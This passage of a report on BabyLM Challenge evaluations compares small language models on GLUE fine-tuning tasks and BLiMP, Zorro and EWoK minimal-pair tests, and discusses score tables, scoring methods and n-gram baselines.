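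The smaller training sets probably make the large tasks more informative about pretraining. A network without pretraining can learn a lot from the 364,000 examples in QQP, as the LEANER-GLUE results showed. With 10,000 examples, more of the score has to come from pretraining.

### Whether the organisers still filter by vocabulary

In 2023, the organisers removed every example containing a word that occurs fewer than two times in the 10-million-word corpus. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, describe a similar filter, but the dataset sizes they list show that the organisers did not apply it to the GLUE tasks. The training sets are full size; MNLI's, for instance, has 392,702 examples. Each test set is half of the official development set, such as 204 of MRPC's 408 pairs and 436 of SST-2's 872 sentences. The organisers did apply the filter to BLiMP,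 reducing it from 67,000 pairs to 59,875.

The fine-tuning tasks still seem to be unfiltered in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (Meyer, 2026) reports RTE scores for eight models, and each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 139, the size of the unfiltered test set in 2024.

GLUE scores from 2023 are not comparable with later ones, because the 2023 data contained only words from the models' training corpus and included fewer examples for fine-tuning. For a GLUE test with familiar vocabulary, the 2023 version of the data is a better choice than the current one.

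### Scores from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, ELC-BERT averaged 78 on the fine-tuning tasks with 100 million words and 74 with 10 million. The best baselines, both versions of OPT-125M, averaged 70 and 62. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. It averaged 81.5 and 76.5, while the best baselines averaged 68.4 and 63.3.

The main results table in the 2025 findings paper combines GLUE with the other language tests. The winner of the 100-million-word track scored 58.4 on this combined measure. GPT-BERT, a baseline the organisers retrained within the new ten-pass limit, scored up to 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner scored 58.3, only slightly above the best baseline's 57.3.

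The next table covers models trained on 100 million words. The majority scores and the 2026 results come from Meyer. The 2024 baseline is LTG-BERT, an earlier model related to GPT-BERT, and the 2026 baseline is GPT-2.

| Task | Test examples | Always the majority label | Baseline 2024 | Winner 2024 | Baseline 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,635 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 69.7 |
| MultiRC | 2,424 | 57.6 | 52.6 | 73.3 | 65.9 |
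| RTE | 139 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| WSC | 52 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 75.0 | 63.5 |
| MRPC | 204 | 68.1 | 83.1 | 94.4 | 85.3 |
| QQP | 20,215 | 62.8 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 71.6 |
| MNLI | 4,908 | 35.7 | 77.7 | 85.2 | 60.8 |
| **Average** | | **57.7** | **67.2** | **80.6** | **67.8** |

The 2024 baseline averaged 67.2 but beat the majority label on only three of the seven tasks, MRPC, QQP and MNLI. The MRPC scores are probably F1 scores rather than accuracies, since no whole number of correct answers out of 204 gives the baseline's 83.1%. Always answering "equivalent" on this test set gives an accuracy of 68.1% but an F1 of 81.0, so the baselines' lead on MRPC is probably only two to four points.

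WSC scores are almost uninformative for most of these models. Six of the eight models in Meyer's comparison got 33 of the 52 examples right, one more than they would have got by always choosing the majority label. On RTE, the 2026 baseline got five more answers right than that strategy would, which could easily be luck.

Small models have room to improve on all seven tasks, since GPT-BERT beat the majority label by at least 13 points on each. But its 2024 scores are not a fair target for 2026 entrants, who have a limit on repeated training. The 2026 evaluation also builds on the 2025 version, whose smaller fine-tuning sets probably explain much of the drop on MNLI and QQP. DeBERTa, which had the highest average of the models Meyer compared (70.9), reached only 62.6 on MNLI. Scores are now further below the ceiling partly because the models are fine-tuned on fewer examples, not because the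 questions are harder.

### How minimal pairs are scored

In a minimal-pair test, the model assigns a probability to each of two sentences and doesn't have to produce a label. It passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The score is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would score 50%.

Take the pair "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The keys to the cabinet is old". A model that reads from left to right gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the probability of the sentence is the product. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they can't affect the comparison. Suppose the model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the rest:

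| Ending | Probability of the verb | Probability of "old" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are old" | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.00040 |
| "is old" | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.00036 |

The model passes because the word after the verb made the correct sentence more probable overall. At the verb itself, the model gave "is" a higher probability, perhaps because the singular "cabinet" comes right before it. A narrow pass like this counts as much as one where the model is nearly certain.

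Models like BERT, which fill in hidden words, don't produce a sentence probability in this way. The usual substitute hides each word in turn and adds up the logarithms:

score(s) = Σ log p(wᵢ | all the other words in s)

Small details of the scoring can change the results. In 2024, the organisers added EWoK, a test of world knowledge that also compares probabilities. Many entrants first reported scores of 60% to 70%, but these were inflated because the software always chose the same option when two probabilities were equal. After the organisers made it choose at random, most models scored between 50% and 60%.

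### BLiMP and Zorro

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, covers 12 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. A program generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 67 templates by filling in different words. GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored 86.1% in 2024, about 2.5 points below human annotators.

Huebner and colleagues (2021) created Zorro because many of BLiMP's words are unfamiliar to a model trained only on speech to children. Zorro uses a smaller vocabulary, and its 23 templates cover 11 of BLiMP's 12 phenomena and two others. They built it for BabyBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa that they trained on 5 million words of child-directed speech. Like the simplified versions of GLUE, Zorro is meant to separate gaps in vocabulary from gaps in other knowledge. Simplifying a GLUE sentence can make its existing label wrong, but Zorro avoids this risk because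 its program generates new sentences from templates.

The challenge also includes a BLiMP supplement with questions and dialogue. One pair offers two answers to the question "Where were you reading?": "By the lake" and "An essay". A model that relies only on the association between reading and essays will choose the wrong one. On tricky pairs like this, OPT-125M scored 31% when trained on 10 million words and 47% when trained on 100 million. The fully trained RoBERTa scored 72%.

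### What fine-tuning adds and hides

Minimal pairs avoid several of GLUE's problems. They have no training set from which a model could learn annotators' habits, and they take little compute to run. BLiMP also has tens of thousands of pairs, compared with 139 examples for RTE. But pairs from the same template test nearly the same thing, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of pairs, and a model's average depends mostly on how many of the 67 templates it can handle.

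Grammar tests such as BLiMP can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in a model's scores after fine-tuning. In 2023, a model called BabyStories scored 78% on BLiMP but 0 on CoLA. The 2024 baseline BabyLlama scored 69.8% on BLiMP and 2.2 on CoLA. Both models had evidently learned some grammar but did not learn to use it to predict the CoLA labels, so a low CoLA score alone can't show that a small model lacks grammatical knowledge.

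Minimal pairs cannot replace MNLI and RTE, however, because sentence probabilities are a poor guide to entailment. One part of the supplement contains pairs such as "If he is growing herbs, then he is growing plants" and "If he is growing herbs, then he is growing basil". Every model in the 2023 comparison scored close to 50%, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 81% on RTE. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* cautions against concluding that the models have learned nothing about such relations, because a sentence that states a false inference can still be probable.

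Another test from 2023, MSGS, examined which rule models learn when the fine-tuning data fits two. For example, every training sentence labeled 1 contains both an adjective and the word "the", as in "The big dog barked", and every sentence labeled 0 contains neither, as in "A dog barked". Each test sentence contains only one of the two, as in "A big dog barked" or "The dog barked". A score of 1 means that the model consistently follows the linguistic rule (the adjective), and −1 means that it consistently follows the surface cue (the word "the").

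On the six ambiguous tasks, OPT-125M trained on 100 million words averaged −0.39, the fully trained RoBERTa averaged −0.37, and ELC-BERT reached 0.10. Most of these models rely more on the surface cue than on grammar, even though they score well above chance on BLiMP. Grammatical knowledge therefore gives little protection against the shortcuts in GLUE, where both grammar and surface cues also help a model fit the training data.

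### Whether BLiMP and GLUE scores agree

Models that do well on BLiMP also tend to do well on the fine-tuning tasks. The correlation between the two averages is about 0.74 among the 11 leading entries and baselines listed for 2023, and about 0.79 among the 12 listed for 2024. These are selected systems, and a few of them strongly affect the correlations. Without the weakest baseline, the 2023 figure falls to 0.64.

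Much of the agreement between the two tests may reflect the amount of training text. The correlation is 0.85 across the eight models in Meyer's comparison, which were trained on either 10 or 100 million words, but slightly negative among the four trained on 100 million. Of these four, DeBERTa had the lowest BLiMP score (74.0) and the highest average after fine-tuning (70.9). Four models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that the two tests can rank different designs first when the amount of text is the same, so a developer choosing between designs has reason to run both.

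### What models learn from 10 and 100 million words

An earlier study, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues found that 10 to 100 million words are enough for a model to encode most of the syntactic and semantic features they tested. Typical language understanding tasks required far more text, which the researchers attributed partly to the need for common-sense knowledge.

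The BabyLM results fit the first finding well. The table shows two designs trained on both amounts of text, GPT-BERT in 2024 and GPT-2 in 2026. Chance accuracy is 50% on BLiMP and EWoK.

| Model | Training words | BLiMP | Fine-tuning tasks | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2 | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1 | 81.5 | 58.4 |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 65.2 | 63.8 | 50.6 |
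| GPT-2 | 100 million | 74.7 | 67.8 | 54.4 |

With 100 million words of training data, world knowledge scores are still close to chance, while GPT-BERT's grammar scores are nearly at the human level. Model design and the number of passes over the data also matter a lot, since GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words does better than GPT-2 trained on 100 million in every column of the table.

The fine-tuning scores fit the second finding less well. In 2023, ELC-BERT averaged 78 after training on 100 million words, compared with 79 for the fully trained RoBERTa. The vocabulary filter may have narrowed this gap by removing examples that required rare words and facts. Large fine-tuning sets with usable shortcuts may have narrowed it too. A small gap on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that 100 million words are enough for language understanding.

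Charpentier and colleagues also followed individual models through training. Every model's BLiMP scores rose as it trained on more words, but scores on several other tests did not. On a test of tracking which objects are in which box, main-track scores started high, fell and then rose again. BLiMP is therefore the more dependable measure for comparing early checkpoints of a small model.

### Simple models on the same pairs

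A model may pass minimal-pair tests without knowing grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) with 5-gram models, which predict each word from the previous four. They trained one model on the words of the child-directed speech used to train BabyBERTa, and another on only the parts of speech of those words.

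On Zorro, the word model scored 63.4% and BabyBERTa 78.9%. But at least one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 templates and about a third of BLiMP's 67. Some of these results are easy to explain. In four of BLiMP's six templates for subject-verb agreement, the verb comes directly after its subject, so knowing which words often occur next to each other is enough to choose the right verb. The other two put another noun in between, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so matching the verb to the first noun gives the right answer.

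The researchers also wrote a simple rule for each template. In one Zorro template, the acceptable sentence always has "the" as its third-to-last word. In another, it always contains "more" or "fewer". These rules solved 94.0% of Zorro and 84.4% of BLiMP. GPT-BERT's BLiMP score was less than two points higher.

These rules are weaker evidence against the models than the number makes them seem. People wrote the rules while looking at the correct answers, whereas a language model gets no labelled BLiMP examples, and there is no reason it would prefer sentences with "the" in a certain position. Still, the rules show that a high score is possible without grammar, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a model has learned any.

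Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that Zorro is a much weaker test than BLiMP, partly because they say a 5-gram model scored 78.9% on Zorro and only 60.5% on BLiMP. But their results table lists 78.9% as BabyBERTa's score and gives the 5-gram model 63.4% on Zorro. This 63.4% is only three points above the BLiMP score, which comes from a model trained on 3.1 billion words of news. The results for the hand-written rules and the individual templates still support their conclusion.

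"Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition" recommends a set of sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with 519 sentence types and eight carefully written examples of each. On 2,391 pairs from this set, a model that predicts each word from the two before it did about as well as BabyBERTa. The comparison favours the simple model, though, because its score was adjusted for sentence length and word frequency and the neural models' scores were not.

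The more convincing result is that the neural models' ratings were less consistent than people's. Human ratings of eight sentences with the same structure varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, while the models' ratings varied by 0.45 to 0.55. The models' judgements therefore depend more on the particular words, which averages over thousands of template sentences don't show.

In reply to such doubts, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* argues that linguists designed minimal pairs to reveal knowledge of syntax, and that near-human BLiMP scores reflect real grammatical generalisations. But a particular template may still have a shortcut, even if it was designed to test syntax. The difference between models' scores is stronger evidence. GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, while the 5-gram model scored 60.5% after training on 31 times as many. Sequences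 of neighbouring words can't explain that gap, although a rule such as "agree with the first noun" could explain some of it.

Developers can check their own results by training a 5-gram model on their pretraining text, running it on the same pairs, and reporting separately how the language model does on the templates where the 5-gram model fails. This is the same kind of check as a hypothesis-only baseline for GLUE.
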